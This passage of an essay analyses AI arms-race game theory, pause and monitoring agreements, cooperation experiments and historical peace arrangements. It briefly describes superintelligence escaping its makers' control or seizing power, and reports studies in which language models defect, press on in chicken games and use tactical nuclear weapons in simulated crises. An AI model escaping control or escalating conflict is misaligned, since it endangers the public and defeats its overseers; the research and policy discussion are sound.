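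The first threat is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They might not attack if they had not noticed what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States could not hide the project, because it would be too big. Its rivals might also hold off if they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Espionage would not solve the problem, because rivals would either keep up by stealing the technology or, if they could not steal it, have more reason to attack.

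A system that could overpower the Chinese army could also overpower the American one if its makers lost control of it. To leave every other AI-equipped army behind, it would have to improve extremely fast, and it would be hardest to control while improving that fast. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country and destroy the democracy the race was meant to protect.

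Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, so they think even very imperfect verification could be enough.

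Anyone who holds both assumptions needs an answer to this argument. But it depends on the size of the dangers, as one of their own examples shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will build one. Persuading such a government requires showing that racing is more dangerous than trusting the rival.

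Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and dispute its payoffs one at a time. Initially, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and being left behind 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because they see several separate routes to catastrophe: AI that seizes power, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. Getting AI to do what its makers intend would deal with only the first.

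They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate the world. The winner would probably need a large lead to do so, and rivals could shrink that lead by stealing models, learning from their outputs or sabotaging data centres. They conclude that, with this lower value, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is barely true on their numbers. A state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and gets 1 by racing instead of 0 if its rival races, so it never does worse by racing. The argument works only if cooperation brings an extra benefit, and they believe it does, through joint safety research and joint work against misuse. If that raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state would do better to hold back whenever it was more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would too.

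They also consider peace by threat, in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They think this might buy time. But better chips and algorithms would eventually let states develop advanced AI without large, visible data centres, and a mistaken missile strike on a data centre could start a nuclear war.

### Leaders and laggards

The rivals in these games are equally matched, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state be ahead. Each state can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe (a figure based on surveys of AI researchers), or pause to make its work completely safe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 1 − W, and C is the harm from a catastrophe. The parameter σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and a high σ makes a lead less reliable.

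If L is a state's chance of losing when both sides do the same thing, it should answer a pause with a pause when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))L − 1,

and it should pause even against a racer when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)L − 1.

These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. With a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas put the boundaries at these values of C:

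| | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | below 1.6 | does not arise | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | does not arise | above 3.7 |

Between equally matched rivals, a pause can last only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The catastrophe must be nearly nine times as bad before the rivals don't need to trust each other. A smaller prize lowers both figures, to 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7.

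Subversion complicates the hope that fear of AI will unite the powers. The same warning can persuade the leading state, which expects to win anyway, to pause, but not the state behind it. The pause in this model is also limited, because one of the two states still goes on to build superintelligence safely. A permanent ban like the one Miotti wants would have different payoffs.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters by AI scientists, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government fears catastrophe more than it wants to win. Hegseth's order to accept imperfect alignment for speed suggests that at least one department cares more about winning.

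*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of investment under uncertainty and reaches the opposite conclusion. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, and the risk of ruin for all grows with the speed of deployment. Under these assumptions, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a player deploys or waits. A higher risk only widens the "suicide region", the paper's term for the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

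The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because in the RAND game too, the danger stops affecting a state's choice once its rival is racing. Fear of a shared catastrophe gives a state reason to hold back only if it expects its rival to hold back too, since otherwise it would not expect its own restraint to make the catastrophe less likely.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

Suppose two states do agree to pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long they could afford to keep the agreement. A leader and a follower six months behind it stop advancing their AI but continue their safety research. In the main example, each state's payoffs are:

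| Outcome for one state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these values from simpler guesses. Survival is worth 1 and control of the future is worth 4, which the two states share equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither state advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a state's payoff, and development subtracts 0.8. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state.

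This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other state restarts its programme and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops paying when the chance of timely discovery, d, satisfies

1.0d + 3.2(1 − d) ≤ 2.5,

or d ≥ 0.32. Inspectors would need to catch only about one breakout in three. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet, though a state that cheated anyway would get away with it two times out of three.

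A discovery is timely if it comes within the response window of w months. If discoveries come at random at an average rate of m a month, the chance of one in that time is 1 − e^(−mw), and deterrence requires mw to be at least 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so w is 12 and m has to be at least 0.032. But monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. This caps m at 0.056, and at that rate the window has to be at least 6.89 months.

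The window shrinks even if both sides comply, because they keep installing chips. Their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years. After month 18.9 the window is shorter than 6.89 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

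The date moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The victim takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The states verifiably match each other's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
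| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, where a six-month lead is decisive | never |

Gan does not offer these dates as forecasts. They are less credible than the model's finding that a pause in research becomes more fragile if the stock of chips keeps growing. This is a serious problem for proposals such as Plan A, in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes pausing frontier AI for five years. In this model, an agreement that also froze the number of chips would keep the pause from becoming more fragile.

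Gan also finds that a greater shared danger can make an agreement harder to enforce. The takeoff scenario behind the example is much more dangerous than the example's payoffs imply, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 per cent after a 36-month pause. At those risks, a leader that discovered a breakout by the follower would rather stay paused than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough that the leader's threat to join one is believable, but the agreement can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

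Gan's monitoring cost understates the difficulty of monitoring because it covers only resources. It leaves out the military secrets inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman think is the main obstacle to arms control. The example may also overstate the gain from cheating, because it treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. Even if the leader paused for all 36 months while the follower cheated, it would still be first, after restarting, to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

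### Problems with the models

All of these results depend on payoffs that researchers chose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how easily that choice can create or remove the problem. In each round of its game, two reckless players earn 2 each and two careful players earn 1 each, so on these payoffs alone both do better by being reckless. The game is a dilemma only because a risk of disaster builds up over the race. Two players who are always careful can expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always reckless can expect 68 × (1 − r), where r is the final risk. Recklessness is therefore collectively worse only if r is above 13 per cent, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a real race.

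It is also not known how leaders value the outcomes. One reader of the forum essay objected that a leader who hoped superintelligence would save him from ageing and death might accept a large risk to get it soon. The essayist doubted that government leaders think this way.

Leaders may also disagree about the danger, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see it alike. For their hostile states, the gain from racing is 1.6. If one government puts the shared danger at 2 and the other puts it at 1, the second will race whatever the first does. The first, knowing this, will race as well, even though it would have preferred to avoid a race. Restraint therefore depends on agreement about the evidence, and warnings that convince only one government may achieve nothing.

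Most models also treat a state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces an election every four years and may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest. Companies have their own reasons to race. And if Katzke and Futerman are right that superintelligence would let its controllers dominate their own country, the people who run a state could gain from a technology that threatens it.

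The last problem matters most for military AI. Nearly all of these models are about AGI or superintelligence, not the weapons and targeting systems that armies are buying now. A rare exception is a scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones or speed up their development. But *GT-HarmBench* tests how language models behave, and the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma by design, so it is no evidence that real governments are in one.

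States racing to build a targeting system may well be in a prisoner's dilemma, though, because the shared danger c is small. If c is 0.1 instead of 1, even the friendlier states in the RAND example are in one, because their gain from racing is 0.4. Katzke and Futerman themselves think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, partly because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. For ordinary military AI, the threat of retaliation is a better hope than arms control.

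Some military uses of AI do threaten everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. AI could help a state find its enemy's submarines and missiles, which would tempt that state to strike first and its enemy to launch early. Swarms of autonomous weapons could knock out nuclear forces or their command systems. And AI could speed up military decisions until leaders had no time to correct a mistake. In these cases c is large even without superintelligence, and rivals have a selfish reason to want limits.

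## Experiments on cooperation, punishment and shared goals

In laboratory games played for small sums of real money, many volunteers keep promises they could profit from breaking, and many pay to punish a cheat even when they gain nothing by it. Game theorists usually assume that players keep a promise only when they benefit from it, which these results show is too pessimistic. How far this helps the case for cooperation between states depends on why the volunteers behaved this way.

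### Talk and fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's claim about covenants in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. They compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine each other, and groups that could talk once and then fine each other. Each player divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool. The pool paid well until players put too many tokens into it, like a fishery with too many boats.

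Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarised the results of this line of experiments. When each player had 25 tokens a round, groups earned these shares of the most they could have earned:

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Fine each other | 39% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% |
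| Agree on their own system of fines | 93% |

Fines alone left groups no better off, because the fines and the fees for imposing them used up the whole gain. Some fined players took revenge on the most cooperative members of the group, guessing that they had imposed the fines. After a single conversation, fines worked much better, and groups kept 69 per cent of the maximum after costs.

Talk worked even though players could see only the group's total investment and could not tell who had broken a promise. They scolded the unknown culprit anyway ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and often that was enough. But talk worked less well when there was more to gain by cheating. Players with 10 tokens each broke their agreements 5 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for players with 25 tokens.

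The last row of the table comes from six groups that could decide whether to have fines. Four agreed on a joint plan and a scale of fines, and their members then cheated only 4 per cent of the time. The two groups that reached no agreement earned 56 per cent of the maximum and cheated 42 per cent of the time. The four may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems (2010)*, a report on a later experiment that Ostrom helped to run, also found that talking helped more than penalties.

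Hobbes therefore underestimated how much verbal agreements can help people cooperate. But the experimenters acted as a kind of sovereign, because they collected every fine and no player could refuse to pay. A state can resist its neighbours' attempts to punish it, and can retaliate.

### Punishment that works and punishment that backfires

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, which they published in its final form in 2000, took away conversation and also any selfish reason to punish. Students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens a round. Every token that a player put into a common project paid 0.4 to each of the four, so the group gained 0.6 overall while the contributor lost 0.6. In one version, players could then see what each of the others had given and pay to reduce their earnings. In the tenth and last round, the average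 contributions were:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

A purely selfish player would never pay to punish in the last round, or to punish someone he would not meet again. If everyone were selfish, the threat of punishment would not be credible and the two columns would be the same. Fehr and Gächter think anger makes the threat credible. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a free rider who had given 2 tokens while they gave 16, and the median anger rating was 6 out of 7.

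Anger might also make it believable when a government threatens to restart a very dangerous AI race if the other side cheats, a threat that Gan found unconvincing. An angry government might carry out the threat even if it suffered greatly as a result. But anger would also make a false accusation more dangerous.

In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less than groups that could not. Among the groups that could punish, those with stable membership were ahead by the fourth round, but those whose members changed every round took nine rounds. Players had to see some punishment before they took the threat seriously, and states in a fast technology race may not have several rounds to learn.

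Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Punishing cost one token and took three from the target. The results for six of the cities show how much the effect varied:

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
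| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara, Russia | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and had no clear effect in the other five. The difference lay mostly in whom players punished. Players everywhere punished free riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, probably in revenge for earlier punishment. Players contributed less in cities where punishment of these contributors was more common (rank correlation −0.90). Such punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare-dodging.

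Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal penalties work best alongside effective law, not as a replacement for it. This counts against the theory that states can do without a sovereign by retaliating against each other, since they would be relying on informal penalties where law is weakest. The analogy is loose, however. With only sixteen samples of students, the study cannot separate the effect of the rule of law from that of other differences between countries. Each group also contained students from only one city, so no American could punish a Chinese player. The study does suggest that the parties to a treaty should agree in advance on what counts as cheating and which penalties are fair, as Ostrom's best groups did. A state that regards a penalty as an act of hostility is likely to retaliate.

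### Paying to avert a shared danger

In those games, players cooperate to get richer. When people respond to a common danger, they give something up to avoid a loss. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment on this kind of cooperation. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they can each pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund. If the fund reaches €120, all of them keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose it all with a probability they know from the start.

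An equal share of the target is €20, so a player's expected earnings are:

| Risk of losing everything | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

When the risk of loss is 90 per cent, the group is in an assurance game. Everyone does far better by paying if the others pay too, but a lone contributor's money is wasted. Only about half of the groups reached the target. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most of the groups that failed narrowly missed it, so their members had paid nearly enough to prevent the loss and still faced it. At lower risks, groups generally failed.

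These players knew the exact risk and agreed about it, whereas governments considering AI do neither. If one of the six believed the risk was 10 per cent while the rest believed it was 90, the sceptic would rather keep €40 and take the chance than pay €20. The other five could still save the group by paying €24 each, and four could make up for two sceptics by paying €30 each. But in a two-player game with a target of €40, a believer could make up for a sceptic only by giving away everything. Two rival powers therefore cannot make up for a sceptic the way a large coalition can, and an arms race is harder still because the sceptic's own programme adds to the danger.

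Changes to the game make success more or less likely. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Groups did better, even when their members came from different cultures. Communication didn't sway determined free riders, but it made cooperative players less inclined to give up when the fund fell behind. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version in which players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer players bore an unfair share of the burden. Rivals of unequal strength would also have to decide how to share the burden fairly.

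### Not knowing how much is enough

In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in which players did not always know how much they had to contribute to avert a catastrophe. When they knew the amount, fear of the catastrophe made cooperation almost certain, even if they were unsure how bad it would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of the amount. Groups still agreed on a common goal, but their members did not contribute enough to reach it.

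A small example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ so much. Suppose ten states can add units of restraint to a shared total. A state loses 1 for each unit it adds, and every state loses 15 if the total falls short of a threshold. If the threshold is 150 and the total is 149, any state should add the last unit, because it loses 1 to avoid losing 15. The same is true if the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 20, because the average is still 15.

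Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, another unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a hundred. This is worth 0.15 to the state that buys it and 1.5 to the ten states together. The group would like somebody to buy it, but no state will, and the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. In general, a state will pay only if

15/w > 1,

where w is the width of the range. The range has to be narrower than 15. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether there is such a dividing line, and found that behaviour changed sharply around it.

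People disagree about how large the danger from AI is and about where it begins. These results suggest that disagreement about where it begins is the greater obstacle to cooperation, provided everyone thinks the danger is large. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before its makers lose control of it, or how far armed forces can automate their decisions before they lose control of a crisis. A government can sincerely sign a declaration that AI might be catastrophic and still believe that its next model is safe. If its rival thinks the danger begins at a different point, each will regard the other as reckless or alarmist.

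More research would help, but perhaps only once it had narrowed the uncertainty enough. In the example, narrowing the range from 100 to 50 would change nothing, while narrowing it to 10 would make restraint in each state's interest. The other remedy is for states to choose a threshold themselves, such as a maximum size for the computing runs that train new models, and attach a definite penalty to crossing it, even though the danger itself would remain uncertain. This works only if the other parties can detect a violation and are willing to act, so it makes enforcement more important.

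### Common goals and common identity

Advocates of global cooperation often hope that a shared task will turn enemies into friends, not just bring them to a bargain. The best-known evidence for this is the Robbers Cave experiment, which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954.

Researchers at a summer camp divided 22 boys of about eleven into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept them apart for a week. Then they held a tournament with prizes for the winning side only. The boys burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals and films did not help, and some of the meals became food fights. So the researchers arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start. Over several days the hostility faded. At the end of the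 tournament, fewer than a tenth of the friends each group named were from the other group. By the end of the camp, the share was about a third for the Rattlers and a quarter for the Eagles.

In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry used Sherif's archive and interviews with former campers to show how much the adults had steered events. Sherif had tried a similar study in New York State a year earlier. The boys there had made friends before the staff separated them, and when the staff tried to stir up trouble, the boys suspected the staff instead of each other. Sherif abandoned that study, and in Oklahoma he kept the groups apart from the start. This weakens his claim that competition by itself makes enemies. It also somewhat supports the appeal to friendship, since the boys who already knew each other refused to fight.

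The larger difficulty is that the boys had no reason to fear the joint task, because neither group could use the restored water supply to dominate the other. A joint project on military AI would teach each side things it could use against its partner. The adults at the camp also controlled the food, the prizes and the way home, and would have stopped any serious violence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rivals can cooperate under a common authority than that they can cooperate without one.

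Nancy Buchan and colleagues (2011), in *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, studied adults from the general population in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each participant divided tokens between a private account, a local fund and a world fund. A token was worth 1 if the participant kept it. In the local fund it paid 0.5 to each of four people, and in the world fund it paid 0.25 to each of twelve, most of them in other countries. A token given to the world fund therefore produced the largest total return but the smallest return for the giver.

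People who said they identified strongly with the world as a whole gave more to the world fund, even after controlling for how much they expected others to give, so greater trust does not fully explain their giving. The finding supports the idea that concern for humanity can change behaviour, much as the prisoner's dilemma disappears once players care enough about each other's gains. But Buchan and colleagues measured an attitude that people already had. They did not show that campaigning can create it or that it survives a threat. Giving to the world fund carried no military risk, such as an Iranian participant helping an American to build a weapon.

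### Language models as players

Armed forces are starting to consult language models, so it matters how the models play such games. In *GT-HarmBench*, 15 models played 1,535 short scenarios against copies of themselves. In the 490 scenarios built as prisoner's dilemmas, the models cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average, but their rates ranged from 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the scenario about autonomous strike drones, Opus advised the defence minister to accept limits, while Grok advised him to speed up.

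The wording also mattered. When the experimenters removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time. Even in assurance games, where the incentives favour trust, the models cooperated only 57 per cent of the time. Advice from a neutral mediator improved the results most, while promises sometimes made them worse. In games of chicken, where each side wants the other to back down but both suffer most if neither does, many models pressed on when told that the other side would give way. Mutual disasters rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent when the models could exchange messages, and to 38 per cent with contracts.

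In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly every game. No model made concessions or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

A government that relies on such advisers may get different policy advice if it changes supplier or if an official rephrases the question. It also cannot count on keeping the same adviser. The companies behind Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before the *GT-HarmBench* researchers could repeat their tests. Two rivals might find it easier to agree if each consulted a cautious model, but neither would know what the other's model was recommending.

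None of this is evidence about how states behave. No real country was at stake, and a language model wrote the *GT-HarmBench* scenarios. Real leaders can ignore their advisers, and in nuclear crises they have so far been much more cautious than Payne's models.

### From volunteers to governments

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment earned an average of $34 for two hours, including $12.50 for turning up, and punishment could not reduce their earnings for a round below zero. Someone who trusted the wrong person lost a small sum and could play again a minute later. None of these games allows a player to win permanently by cheating, as a decisive breakout in military AI might.

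People sometimes govern themselves when their livelihoods are at stake. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, cites studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world that challenge the belief that governments always manage resources better than users do. In Nepal, canals that farmers built from mud, rock and sticks produced better harvests than concrete canals run by national agencies. But farmers on the same canal can see one another's fields, and taking too much water does not give a farmer the power to conquer the others.

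Visibility matters in the laboratory as well. Fehr and Gächter's players saw exactly what everyone contributed, at no cost and with no risk of giving away a secret. Military inspectors can seldom see a country's weapons under those conditions, which is why Coe and Vaynman think arms control is so rare.

Milinski told Inter Press Service that his results worried him because half the groups failed even though his students had a clear goal and simple rules. He added that cooperation declines as groups get larger. Group size makes military AI an easier problem than the climate, since only a few states lead the race. Those states also deal with each other repeatedly, as the members of Fehr and Gächter's stable groups did, but over decades. They have diplomats and intelligence services, while the participants in the experiments had only a few minutes at a screen.

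A student in a cooperation experiment risks only his own money, while a head of government who accepts a limit on military AI risks the safety of millions of people. Conceding more than the rival does can also look negligent, and voters or generals may remove a leader who does it. A government may therefore refuse a risk that most of its citizens would take in the laboratory.

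## Case histories of attempts to end conflict or pool power

Governments have nevertheless taken such risks, usually after a terrible war. In 1815 the great powers of Europe agreed to manage the continent's disputes together. In 1928 fifteen states renounced war, and in 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if an international authority took control of the technology. All three ended in disappointment. Argentina and Brazil, which had not fought each other for well over a century, ended their nuclear rivalry more quietly and with much better results.

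### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleonic France, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia set out to run Europe's affairs jointly, and in 1818 they admitted France as well. Historians call this arrangement the Concert of Europe. It had no staff or army, and its members wrote down almost nothing beyond a few treaties. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, finds four principles in those treaties. The great powers alone would decide the affairs of the continent. None of them would change Europe's borders without consulting the rest. They would meet when trouble arose. And they would favor conservative monarchies over governments that had come to power by revolution.

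For almost forty years this worked well. The great powers did not fight each other between 1815 and 1853, and borders barely changed. According to data Lascurettes cites, no European state ceased to exist before 1859. He counts 26 meetings over the Concert's life, though monarchs or foreign ministers attended fewer than ten of them. Russia had several chances to partition the declining Ottoman Empire but held back at its partners' urging.

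The members all dreaded another Napoleon and the kind of revolution that had produced the first one. Their rough equality also helped them cooperate. According to the encyclopedia entry *Concert of Europe*, they were equal mostly in their power to make trouble, since any of the five could wreck a general agreement by force or guile. They also took care not to humiliate one another. They ended the occupation of France after three years because they thought only a fairly contented France would keep the peace.

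The Concert's lack of formal rules was an advantage at first. When Prussia wanted to annex Saxony in 1815, the other powers pressed it into accepting less. Lascurettes thinks a formal Prussian veto might have ended the Concert as soon as it began.

In 1816 Tsar Alexander I suggested to Britain that the European powers reduce their armies together. Viscount Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, thought it would be too complicated to settle the size of each army, and nothing came of the idea. The powers stayed armed because they were still rivals, although they had agreed on how to handle their rivalry.

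The trouble began when the allies disagreed about the common danger. When revolutions broke out in Spain and Naples in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they would use force if necessary against revolutionary states that threatened others. Castlereagh refused to accept this as a general rule, but Austria invaded Naples anyway and restored the old regime. After 1830 both Britain and France had more liberal governments, and Lord Palmerston, who dominated British foreign policy for decades, encouraged foreign liberals and sometimes gave them material help. Hobbes had predicted that allies would fall out once some of them came to see the common enemy as a friend, which is a fair description of what happened.

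The revolutions of 1848 drove the last of the Concert's founders from power. Their successors did not know each other as well and had to pay more attention to opinion at home, where it was hard to defend cooperating with a hated foreign regime. Five years later, an obscure quarrel between France and Russia over the Ottoman Empire, of the kind the Concert used to settle, grew into the Crimean War. Britain and France beat Russia and imposed a humiliating peace. Great-power conferences continued until 1914 and solved some smaller problems, but they could not prevent the wars that unified Italy and Germany.

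The Concert worked best among ministers who could ignore their citizens, such as Castlereagh, who was so unpopular that onlookers hissed at his coffin. Lascurettes blames its decay partly on leaders who could no longer ignore them. This runs against Kant's hope that governments answerable to their citizens would be more peaceful.

Historians disagree about whether the Concert deserves credit for the peace. Sceptics such as Korina Kagan, Matthew Rendall and Branislav Slantchev argue that it never really existed or that its high-minded language had little effect on what states did. Others date its end to the 1820s, the Crimean War or 1914. Skidelsky (2023), in *What the Concert of Europe Can Teach Us About Preserving Peace*, leans towards 1914 and credits the Concert with helping to keep Europe largely free of major wars for a century.

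The long peace is weak evidence by itself, because countries exhausted by twenty years of fighting might have avoided war anyway. The many occasions on which a power passed up an easy gain to keep the others' goodwill are better evidence. They suggest that rivals can restrain themselves for decades without anyone to enforce the bargain. But the Concert fell far short of worldwide cooperation. Its five governments kept the peace among themselves partly by deciding the fate of other countries. The liberal republic of Genoa, for example, lost its independence in the settlement of 1815.

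### The Kellogg–Briand Pact

In 1927 the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, proposed that France and the United States promise never to go to war with each other. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, did not want anything that looked like an alliance with France, so he suggested inviting every country. Fifteen countries signed the pact in Paris on 27 August 1928, among them Germany, Italy and Japan, and most other nations signed later, according to Honest History's *From the archives of war and peace*.

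The *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928) is only a few sentences long. The parties renounce war "as an instrument of national policy" in Article I and agree to settle all their disputes by peaceful means in Article II. The treaty creates no court to decide who has broken the promise and no penalty for breaking it. Several governments stated that they kept the right of self-defence, and each would judge for itself when it was defending itself.

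Supporters of the Kellogg-Briand Pact expected public opinion to sustain it. The pact was very popular, and signing it required almost nothing of governments. The US Senate approved it in January 1929 with one vote against, and a few weeks later voted to build fifteen cruisers.

The pact came into force on 24 July 1929, when Japan became the last of the fifteen signatories to ratify it, according to the American proclamation in *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928*. Its first test came within months, when China and the Soviet Union fought over a railway in Manchuria. Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor, reminded both countries of their promise. The Soviet government replied that it was surprised to receive advice from a country that did not recognise it.

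The test that discredited the pact also took place in Manchuria. In September 1931 Japanese officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese, and used this as a pretext to overrun the region. Japan never declared war and described its campaign as self-defence. Stimson announced that the United States would not recognise any change made in breach of the pact. The League of Nations sent a commission, which took about a year to report that the Japanese action was not legitimate self-defence. Nobody imposed sanctions. Japan left the League in 1933 and kept Manchuria. Two years later Italy invaded Ethiopia, and Citizendium's *Treaty providing for the renunciation of war* notes that Kellogg, by then retired, cited the pact against that invasion.

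Breaking the pact brought no penalty until after the Second World War, when the Allies charged German and Japanese leaders with crimes against peace. The accused objected that no law had made aggressive war a crime when they waged it. The prosecutors at Nuremberg and Tokyo relied on the pact, according to World History Commons, and similar wording also appears in the Charter of the United Nations.

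Historians long treated the pact as an example of naivety. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro have made the best case for it, arguing that it took away the legal right of conquest and so changed what states could hope to gain from war. Whether conquest became rarer after 1928 is a statistical question, but even if it did, the pact did not stop Japan or Germany from going to war. The treaty had no means of enforcement, and no one was punished for breaking it until the victors of a world war punished the losers.

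### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, told the commission that nobody would have faith in a treaty that merely outlawed the atomic bomb, because "simple renunciation" had failed before. He called for "an international law with teeth in it" (*The Baruch Plan*, Atomic Archive, 1946).

Most of the plan came from a proposal that a group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had written that spring for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Their proposal, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), rejected both a simple ban and a ban with inspectors. It called instead for an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every dangerous plant, and do all the research on nuclear explosives.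 States and private firms could still do safe work under licence.

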